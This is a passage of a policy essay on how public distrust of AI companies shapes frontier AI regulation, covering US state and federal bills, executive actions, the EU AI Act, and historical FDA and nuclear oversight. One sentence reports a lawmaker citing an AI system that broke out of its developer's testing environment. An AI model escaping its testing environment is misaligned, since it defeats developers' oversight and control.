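The best-known evidence that trust is easier to lose than to gain comes from a 1993 study by the psychologist Paul Slovic. He had 103 college students read 45 imaginary news items about a large nuclear plant in their community. Some items were good news, such as a year with no reported safety problems, and others were bad, such as officials covering up a potential problem. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated how much on a scale from 1 to 7.

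Bad news had much more effect than good news. The only good item with a substantial effect described an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down if they thought it unsafe.

The students were predicting their own reactions, which people often do badly. The good and bad items were also hard to compare, because a cover-up is a specific event, while a year without problems is mostly an absence of news. In 2005 the psychologists Mathew White and Richard Eiser found that the asymmetry depended on how specific the information was and how dangerous the industry seemed.

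Existing attitudes also matter. In 2004 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon reported a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news had more effect than good news, both overall and among people in the middle, but people with firm views mostly interpreted events to fit what they already believed. So a clean audit may do little to persuade someone who is already hostile to AI companies. It has a better chance with the many Americans who have no settled view of a particular firm, although a scandal would probably affect them even more.

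It can be rational for bad news to lower trust more than good news raises it. Suppose a careful plant avoids accidents in 99% of years and a careless one in 90%, and someone thinks a plant is equally likely to be either. A year without an accident should raise her belief that the plant is careful only from 50% to 52%, while an accident should lower it to 9%. A year without an accident is weak evidence of care because careless plants usually avoid accidents too.

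By the same reasoning, an audit could build more trust if careless companies were more likely to fail it. If 95% of careful AI companies would pass an audit but 90% of careless ones would too, a pass should raise someone's belief that a company is careful from 50% to only 51%. If half of the careless companies would fail, a pass should raise it to 66%. Redactions and limits on access reduce the credit a company gets for passing, because they make it easier for a careless company to pass or harder for outsiders to know whether it could have.

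A stricter audit will also report more problems, so it could at first reduce trust in the companies that need trust most. Safety advocates should not mind that, since audits are meant to give people accurate beliefs, and some companies may deserve less trust than they have. But the risk of losing trust gives an unpopular company a reason to prefer a lenient auditor for as long as it can choose one.

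In Slovic's exception to the rule, students said they would trust a plant more if outsiders could close it, though this was a single item in a small study. None of the AI evaluators in the table can stop a training run or a release. A company could give an auditor that power by contract, but the legal authority in Slovic's example would have to come from a legislature.

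## What frontier AI law has been adopted so far, and what has blocked the rest

California and New York have enacted safety laws for frontier AI companies, and the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill in May 2026. Congress has enacted nothing comparable. Neither the California nor the New York law lets an auditor or official stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, although both legislatures had earlier approved bills that prohibited such releases.

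### The state laws

The strictest of these bills was California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to be able to shut down their models. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

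A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

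An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

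Illinois's SB 315 requires the audits that California dropped. It too has a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $3 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state measures with a federal draft.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirror what the companies already do became law. This pattern and the companies' lobbying against the stricter bills suggest industry influence, but they don't prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, because the two governors may have had their own doubts. Newsom appointed a panel of experts after his veto, and SB 53 largely follows its advice to begin with transparency.

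### The fight over preemption

A company that operates in every state would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and it would like a lax federal law even more. In 2025, a provision in the federal budget bill would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restrict AI. Negotiators cut the period to five years, but their compromise collapsed and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had wanted to block state laws voted with the majority once they knew they had lost.

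Republicans later dropped a similar block on state AI laws from the annual defense bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. President Trump also tried to block these laws by executive order, which drew threats of legal action, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override, for three years only, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In exchange, it would create federal safety duties modeled on the state laws. Large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor, who would report every six months on whether the company was following the rules and whether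 its precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

The draft appeared days after Illinois passed its audit bill. The timing was probably not a coincidence, according to *A view from DC*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the text doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

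In July the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs from the June draft in three ways that matter here:

- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days with the possibility of renewal. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.
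- The licensed auditors would assess only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Companies below that level but above a lower threshold would need a simpler annual audit.
- Preemption would cover fewer subjects but would have no end date. States could not impose their own duties on developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, auditing or reporting incidents. They also could not make a developer get approval before releasing a model in order to reduce catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws, such as those on negligence.

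The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the preemption clause targets the California, New York and Illinois measures.

The auditors would accept a developer's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model is expected to produce $2 trillion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, so the model would pass, even if a $1 billion precaution could have removed the danger. People who distrust AI companies might also ask who would receive the $2 trillion.

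The bill would make licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if they wrongly passed the model involved, unless the victim can prove willful misconduct. The government could still revoke the auditor's license.

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

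| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it would offer in return |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI, for ten years (later five) | No federal safety duties for frontier developers |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to suspend a model |
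| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet published | A duty of care and power to block a release |

### How distrust affects the bargain

Preempting state AI safety rules now clearly requires greater concessions on federal regulation. In 2025, supporters of preemption sought ten years without state rules and offered no federal safety rules in return. Fourteen months later, two senior Republican senators were discussing giving the government the power to block models.

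Distrust probably contributed, because it gives opponents of preemption an argument. Matsui (2025), a House Democrat from California, argued in a letter that public trust would erode if Congress blocked state laws without a meaningful federal alternative. A legislator who votes for preemption alone can expect advertisements accusing her of doing big tech a favor. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group focused on AI safety, ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before her draft was released.

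Pew found that 59% of Americans distrusted AI companies in both 2024 and 2026, so the level of distrust cannot explain why preemption came to require larger concessions when it did. Over the same period, more states passed frontier laws, which gave the companies more to gain from preemption, and AI systems caused serious security incidents. The share of Americans who named AI as a priority also tripled, which would have made the existing distrust more dangerous for politicians.

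Distrust can also sink a bill that contains real safety duties. The clearest evidence comes from two union leaders, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes them calling the June draft a "giveaway to the AI industry" that would give free rein to billionaires "who have already shown they cannot be trusted". Yet the draft would have required outside audits of those billionaires' companies, which neither California nor New York requires.

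It is harder to show that distrust defeated the draft. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it on the day of its release because it did not "meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026). The commission was objecting to the draft's weakness and did not mention who supported it. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the draft's preemption of state laws. Safety groups tended to like the audits but dislike the preemption.

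NetChoice, which represents technology companies, also objected to the draft, calling the auditing "aggressive" and a possible risk to trade secrets. Republicans were divided too. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, favored preemption but planned to look to a committee chairman for a bill instead of Obernolte. Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". These disagreements would have made the draft hard to pass even if every Democrat had trusted Anthropic and OpenAI.

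Much of the disagreement is over whether a federal law should set a floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which would bar states from demanding more. Critics of the June draft said it would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling. A voter who distrusts both Congress and the companies has good reason to prefer a floor, because a state could still act if a federal agency became lax. But a floor would leave companies with different rules in different states, giving them much less reason to accept the federal duties.

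Distrust has also encouraged proposals for government ownership of AI companies. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan for the federal government to take a 50% stake in the largest AI firms, with voting shares and board seats that would let it block decisions that hurt the public. The plan responds directly to a legitimacy deficit because it would take power away from the companies, whereas an audit tells people how the companies use their power. But a government that owned half of OpenAI would profit from its growth, which might make it a more lenient regulator. President Trump also said in June that he would discuss government stakes with AI companies.

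### Executive action

In early June 2026, while Congress was still debating, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day government review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government article by Obernolte and Trahan. The review covers cybersecurity and national security, and the order expressly creates no license.

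On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the legal publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. Companies that saw a rival forced to withdraw its models will probably be more reluctant to decline a voluntary review.

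The rules of this system are not public. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials treat all companies alike or set a harder test for those on bad terms with the White House. The government stopped an Anthropic product over the company's objections, as a strict regulator would, but Anthropic had no published standard to meet.

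LawAI, a legal research institute, made a similar complaint about "the Fable incident", apparently the action against Anthropic, which makes the Fable models. LawAI called the Obernolte–Trahan draft the first serious attempt to deal with such risks in a transparent and democratically legitimate way, but opposed passing it as written. It asked for narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill moved toward both requests, although it dropped the three-year limit.

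The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect the public from secret rules and companies from sudden ones. An administration might still get around the clause by citing a different reason, such as ordinary trade policy.

Security concerns explain these actions better than public pressure does. The June order was about cyberattacks and national security, while voters complain more about jobs, misinformation and electricity bills. An administration that wanted to reassure voters would also have published its rules and taken credit for them. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) includes the sponsors' reasons for the bill. Representative Erin Houchin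 pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Trahan came closest to mentioning distrust when she said that Americans "deserve confidence" that companies develop the most powerful models responsibly.

Politicians' stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives, so public opinion may have influenced them even if they didn't say so. The administration took little political risk when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, because few voters were likely to defend the company. It is harder to do this to a popular company. Public pressure may have mattered more later in the year, when the White House announced its voluntary accord with AI companies five weeks before the midterms.

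### What the new Congress can pass

The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but Democrats will control both chambers.

Democrats will not have enough votes to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. Three days after the election, they had won 259 House seats and 54 Senate seats. With those seats and everyone voting, they would need 31 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators to override one. Ending a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote, takes 60 senators, so even that would require six Republicans.

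Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the president's veto to keep regulation light, because the administration prefers it that way. That fits the administration's opposition to state laws better than the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models. A president who has already stopped a model might sign a bill that gives him clear authority to do it again, particularly if the bill also overrides state laws.

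Democrats also have some bargaining power. Preemption can't pass without their votes, so companies that want a single national standard will have to offer them something. Ted Lieu, a leader of the House commission, said in June that the commission would have its own framework ready for Democratic leaders by the end of the year. If the new majority insists on keeping stronger state laws, it can probably pass a bill in the House but will struggle to get the president's signature. If it accepts preemption, the unions and civil liberties groups that opposed the June draft will oppose its bill too.

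Democrats could also attach safety rules to a bill that the president is reluctant to veto, such as the annual defense bill. In January 2021, Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defense bill. Committees can also hold hearings and subpoena documents without the president's signature, so in its first months, long before a bill became law, the new majority could try to force the administration to disclose its testing framework.

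If the two sides cannot agree, states will keep legislating, companies will face several sets of mostly light rules, and no federal law will require an audit or give officials clear power to stop a model.

### Britain and the European Union

Progress has also been slow in Britain, where the veto and the filibuster are not obstacles and a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass what it wants. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to create them when the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, surveyed the public about AI rules. TechRound reports that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, and 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

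If both figures come from the same respondents, at least 73% both wanted a regulator and suspected that the government would favor the companies it was supposed to control. That suspicion helps to explain why they wanted the regulator to be independent. The case also shows that a large majority can achieve little when a government hopes for investment from AI companies and few people base their vote on the issue.

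The European Union has adopted the strictest law so far. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

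Distrust of frontier AI companies cannot have prompted the EU AI Act, because the Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and when few people had heard of OpenAI. Legislators later amended the pending bill to add duties for general-purpose models, much as the European Parliament amended a pending privacy bill after the Snowden revelations.

After the law passed, companies and several governments complained about its burden. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The EU has since revised its timetable. The delay mainly concerned these high-risk uses, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025.

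## Strict oversight: medicines and nuclear power

An American company may not sell a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides it is safe and effective. A company also needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a commercial nuclear reactor. Both agencies can demand information that companies would rather keep private, and both have stopped products or plants over the owners' objections. The state AI laws passed so far give no official that kind of power over a model.

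Public distrust helped to produce strict oversight of both medicines and nuclear power. People lost confidence in drug companies while gaining confidence in the drug regulator. But with nuclear power, they lost confidence in the regulator first, when most Americans still wanted more reactors.

### The 1937 elixir

In 1937 American law did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. According to the FDA's history of the period, a bill to replace the weak 1906 food and drug law stalled in Congress for five years, although reformers had an exhibit of harmful but legal products that a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors".

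That summer the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats.

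The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the medicine, and they and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The legal grounds for seizing it were that the word "elixir" implied the product contained alcohol, and it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to take it.

President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. The act required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the agency did not object within a limited time, the company could go ahead.

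*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes a rival to capture theory, the "tragedy" account of regulation, in which a dramatic event stirs up the public and elected officials respond with rules. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who also helped to write the strict definition of regulatory capture, thinks the tragedy explains less of the elixir case than it appears to. A former FDA employee summarizes his evidence in an Asterisk review of his history of the agency. The FDA had wanted the power to approve drugs for some time, and the deaths at first received limited news coverage. Public sympathy grew after a government report drew attention to the death of a young white girl. On his account, the agency and its allies used the deaths to get a law passed.

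### Thalidomide and a stalled bill

In the 1950s, doctors and the public respected drug companies. That began to change in 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on expensive new drugs of doubtful value. A former medical director of a drug company testified that the companies "market so many of their failures". The hearings led to hostile headlines but no law. By the summer of 1962, the FDA had helped to draft a reform bill, but it was failing in Congress.

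Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it for sale in the United States because she thought the company had not tested it adequately. In July 1962 the staff of Kefauver's subcommittee leaked her story to Morton Mintz of the Washington Post, who presented her as a heroine. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Kefauver alerted the press to revive his bill. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August. Both houses passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, according to the FDA, and Kennedy signed it eight days later.

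While the US application was pending, the manufacturer gave more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 American doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients as an "experiment". Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman counts ten American babies with deformities whose mothers had taken these tablets early in pregnancy. The FDA's figure of 17 probably includes mothers who got the drug abroad.

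The best-known part of the new law, the requirement that companies prove a drug works, had little to do with the thalidomide scandal. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the existing safety rule had already kept it off the market. The law addressed the scandal through new controls on human testing, including a requirement for patients' consent. Congress left out other provisions of Kefauver's bill, and Greene and Podolsky's *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* notes that the problems they covered, such as affordability, remain. The scandal won the votes to pass the law, but much of what passed was already in the draft, which supports Culpepper and Lee's point that a scandal does most for reform when someone has a bill ready.

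### How trust in the regulator mattered

The 1962 law also removed the FDA's deadline, so a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency didn't respond in time. A company had to submit its plan for human trials in advance, and the FDA could change or end the trials. Evidence of effectiveness had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The government then applied the new standard to older drugs. Its contractors retested those approved between 1938 and 1962, according to the Neal Museum, and the FDA removed the ineffective ones from the market.

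Seidman illustrates the burden with applications from Parke-Davis. The company submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 pages for the anesthetic ketamine in 1968. These were different kinds of drugs, and the jump to 12,370 pages came in the year the law passed, so the law can't have caused all of the growth.

Carpenter (2007) argues in *Reputation and Power* that Congress gave officials so much power over a large industry because the FDA "possesses a reputation that inspires praise and fear". Patients saw it as a protector, scientists respected its accuracy, and companies feared it. In both crises the agency had just shown its competence, by recovering the elixir in the first and refusing to approve thalidomide in the second. Carpenter said in the Harvard Gazette article *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010)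 that people believed the agency had kept them safe.

This fits the model of Aghion and colleagues, in which people compare how much they trust an industry with how much they trust the officials who would regulate it. Distrust of drug companies gave Congress a reason to act, and trust in the FDA made it reasonable to choose an approval system over alternatives such as larger fines.

Carpenter recognizes that cause and effect are hard to separate here, because the agency's power and reputation reinforce each other. An agency that can block a dangerous drug has more chances to look heroic than one that can only check labels. Still, it is hard to imagine that the 1962 vote would have been unanimous if Kelsey had approved thalidomide. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the finished book in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the history but finds it less useful for understanding what motivates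 regulators.

### The dispute over delayed drugs

The number of new drugs fell sharply after 1962. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) counted an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many there would have been without the 1962 law, he built a simple model that predicted new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available, and fitted it to the years before the law. It predicted about 41 a year afterwards, so he blamed the law for the whole decline.

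Having fewer new drugs would do no harm if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors, sales of a new drug would start high and fall as they learned the truth. But sales of drugs introduced before 1962 held up well over four years, which suggested to him that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. According to Seidman's summary of Peltzman's figures, the law saved consumers roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $350–450 million through fewer drugs, less information and weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases. That estimate leaves out safety, which he treated separately and more speculatively.

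One of Peltzman's own checks gave a result more favorable to the law. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 (20%) as ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 (just under 10%) from 1964–70. With so few drugs, the drop could be chance. Peltzman gave the result little weight because the money wasted on such drugs was small compared with the value of the other new drugs.

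Peltzman's critics included FDA officials, who told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that the decline in new drugs had begun before the law. They were right, since the number fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that earlier fall, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data. The officials also said that the number of truly important drugs had stayed stable. Peltzman replied that the agency's judgment of importance was subjective and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a drop.

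Britain offers a better test, because it did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (Danzon and Keuffel, 2007) reviews a study by Grabowski and colleagues that compared the two countries during the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline would therefore probably have happened without the American law, perhaps because the easy discoveries were running out. But the researchers still attributed a 2.3-fold increase in the cost of each new American drug to the law. That figure may be too low, since British companies developing drugs for the American market also had to meet its rules.

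The pharmacologist William Wardell showed the harm to patients more concretely by listing drugs that British patients had and Americans lacked. Econlib cites his estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill, reached them five years late. His evidence had more effect on the FDA than Peltzman's economic analysis. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau conceded that some drugs available only abroad offered potential gains, and called the lag "an inevitable result" of the law's standards.

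Delay sometimes protected people, though. Peltzman had named the heart drug practolol to the senators as an example of what Americans were missing, but it turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The law also did not cause every delay. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several of its staff told Seidman that a single distrustful official was responsible.

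Public suspicion of the industry made this problem harder to fix. The FDA's commissioner complained in 1974 that Congress had held countless hearings about drugs the agency had approved and, as far as he could find, none about its failure to approve one. People harmed by an approved drug can testify, but those who die for lack of a drug that nobody has developed never know it. When the FDA moved two cautious reviewers to other jobs, associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused it of serving the industry. A later inquiry found that managers had used improper methods to sideline reviewers hostile to companies, but that the industry did not dominate the agency.

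The lag eventually closed. Patients with AIDS and cancer demanded faster access in the 1980s, and from 1992 companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. The median review time for priority drugs fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 months in 2003. Danzon and Keuffel describe research by Mary Olson that linked the faster reviews to many more reports of serious side effects. Olson estimated that the side effects offset only 8 to 11% of the years of life saved by earlier access, a figure that relies on another economist's estimate of how much the new drugs extended life.

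### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the jobs of encouraging private companies to build nuclear reactors and making sure the reactors were safe. Every safety requirement made the first job harder, so critics had reason to suspect the commission of going easy on the industry.

By the early 1970s they also had evidence. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's handling of environmental reviews made a "mockery" of the law. The following year the commission held public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which flood an overheating reactor with water. Some of its researchers testified that they doubted the systems had been shown to work, and critics accused the AEC of keeping such doubts quiet.

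The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. The NRC took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and promotion. Distrust was only part of the reason. After the 1973 oil embargo, the White House also wanted a single agency for energy research, and splitting the AEC was a way to create one.

Nuclear power itself was still popular. Harris polls in the mid-1970s found that about 60% of Americans wanted more reactors and roughly 20% did not. But the AEC had lost legitimacy as a judge of safety, so Congress transferred safety regulation to the NRC. Most of the NRC's regulatory staff came from the AEC, however, and a presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded in 1979 that some of the old promotional attitude remained.

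### Three Mile Island and the rules that followed

President Carter had appointed the Kemeny Commission because of an accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material, and the average radiation dose to people living nearby was smaller than a chest X-ray gives.

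For more than a year afterwards the NRC issued no new full-power licenses. It also ordered the owners of reactors with a similar design to keep them shut until they had made changes. Its longer-term requirements applied to existing plants as well as new ones:

- Operators had to train more thoroughly, and each shift needed an adviser with technical education.
- Plants had to improve their control rooms and add instruments that would show whether water still covered the core.
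- Companies had to prepare emergency plans, with local governments, for the area within about ten miles.

The NRC enforced these rules. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The industry's own inspectors, at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, relied on the NRC's power to close plants when they pressed a badly run plant to improve.

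Emergency planning also gave distrustful communities a way to stop a reactor. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion, but the county decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely, the state backed it, and both refused to take part in the emergency plan. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let it license a plant without local cooperation, and in April 1989 it gave Shoreham a full-power license. By then the owner had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never sold power commercially.

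### What regulation did to the cost of reactors

Reactors became far more expensive over this period. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office compared the forecast and final costs of 75 American reactors, excluding interest. Those begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice the forecast, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 nearly four times. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus reported that reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median construction time 2.2 times that of earlier reactors and a median cost 2.8 times as high.

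The new rules don't explain the whole rise in costs. The same researchers found that costs had already roughly tripled among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Regulation was tightening in those years too, so it may have contributed to the earlier rise. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987 and found that more than half came from "soft" costs such as engineering and supervision. Some of that was due to bad management and some to engineers redoing their work because the rules had changed, but nobody has a clear way to separate the two.

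Interest makes the division even harder. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a reactor in equal yearly amounts and pays no interest until the reactor opens. The table shows how much interest the company would owe by then.

| Construction time | At 5% a year | At 12% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $0.16 billion | $0.43 billion |
| 12 years | $0.36 billion | $1.13 billion |

Doubling the construction time at 5% interest adds $0.2 billion, and raising the interest rate on a six-year project adds $0.27 billion. Doing both adds $0.97 billion, about half of which comes from the two acting together. American utilities faced both problems in 1981, when their borrowing costs climbed above 15% while new safety rules were delaying their projects. Some also deliberately slowed construction because they were short of cash or no longer needed the electricity.

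Falling demand is the best explanation for the cancelled plants. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year, doubling every decade, and utilities ordered reactors on the assumption that this would continue. After the oil shock, growth fell to around 3%. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. They eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors, roughly 40 of them before the accident. The cancellations included every reactor ordered from 1974 to 1978. Stricter rules probably also caused some of the cancellations.

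### Whether strictness made people safer

The best evidence for drug regulation is thalidomide, which harmed thousands of children elsewhere and few in the United States. This supports the 1938 law, since the stricter 1962 law did not exist yet, though Seidman thinks the country was also lucky to have Frances Kelsey reviewing the drug. Danzon and Keuffel found far fewer studies of the 1962 law's benefits than of its costs. The benefits are difficult to measure because they include accidents that never happened.

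American reactors have run better since 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s, and plants now produce about 90% of their maximum output, up from 56% in 1980. No American commercial plant has had a meltdown since 1979. The NRC, the industry's inspectors and operators' growing experience all contributed to this improvement.

Strict rules could still have caused deaths if they kept coal plants running. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year, so one that replaced coal might prevent about 175 deaths a year. The cost figures can't establish how many such reactors regulation prevented. As with deaths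 from delayed drugs, no family could trace a death from coal pollution to a decision by the regulator.

### Whether it restored trust

Drug companies are under strict oversight, yet in Morning Consult's data, distrust of prescription medicine brands is about as common as distrust of AI brands. People still take the medicines, presumably in part because they expect someone other than the manufacturer to have checked them.

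That arrangement depends on the regulator's own reputation, which can fall. According to Asterisk, the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% by 2006. Between those years, the agency had been slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. Its reliance on fees from drug companies had also raised suspicions that it was beholden to them.

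For nuclear power, new rules did little to restore public support. Support for more reactors fell after the accident, and by the mid-1980s, with the rules in force, most Americans were opposed. Gallup found 62% in favor of nuclear energy in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. The NRC's rules changed too little over those 15 years to explain these swings, which probably had more to do with energy prices and the climate.

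### How long strict oversight lasts

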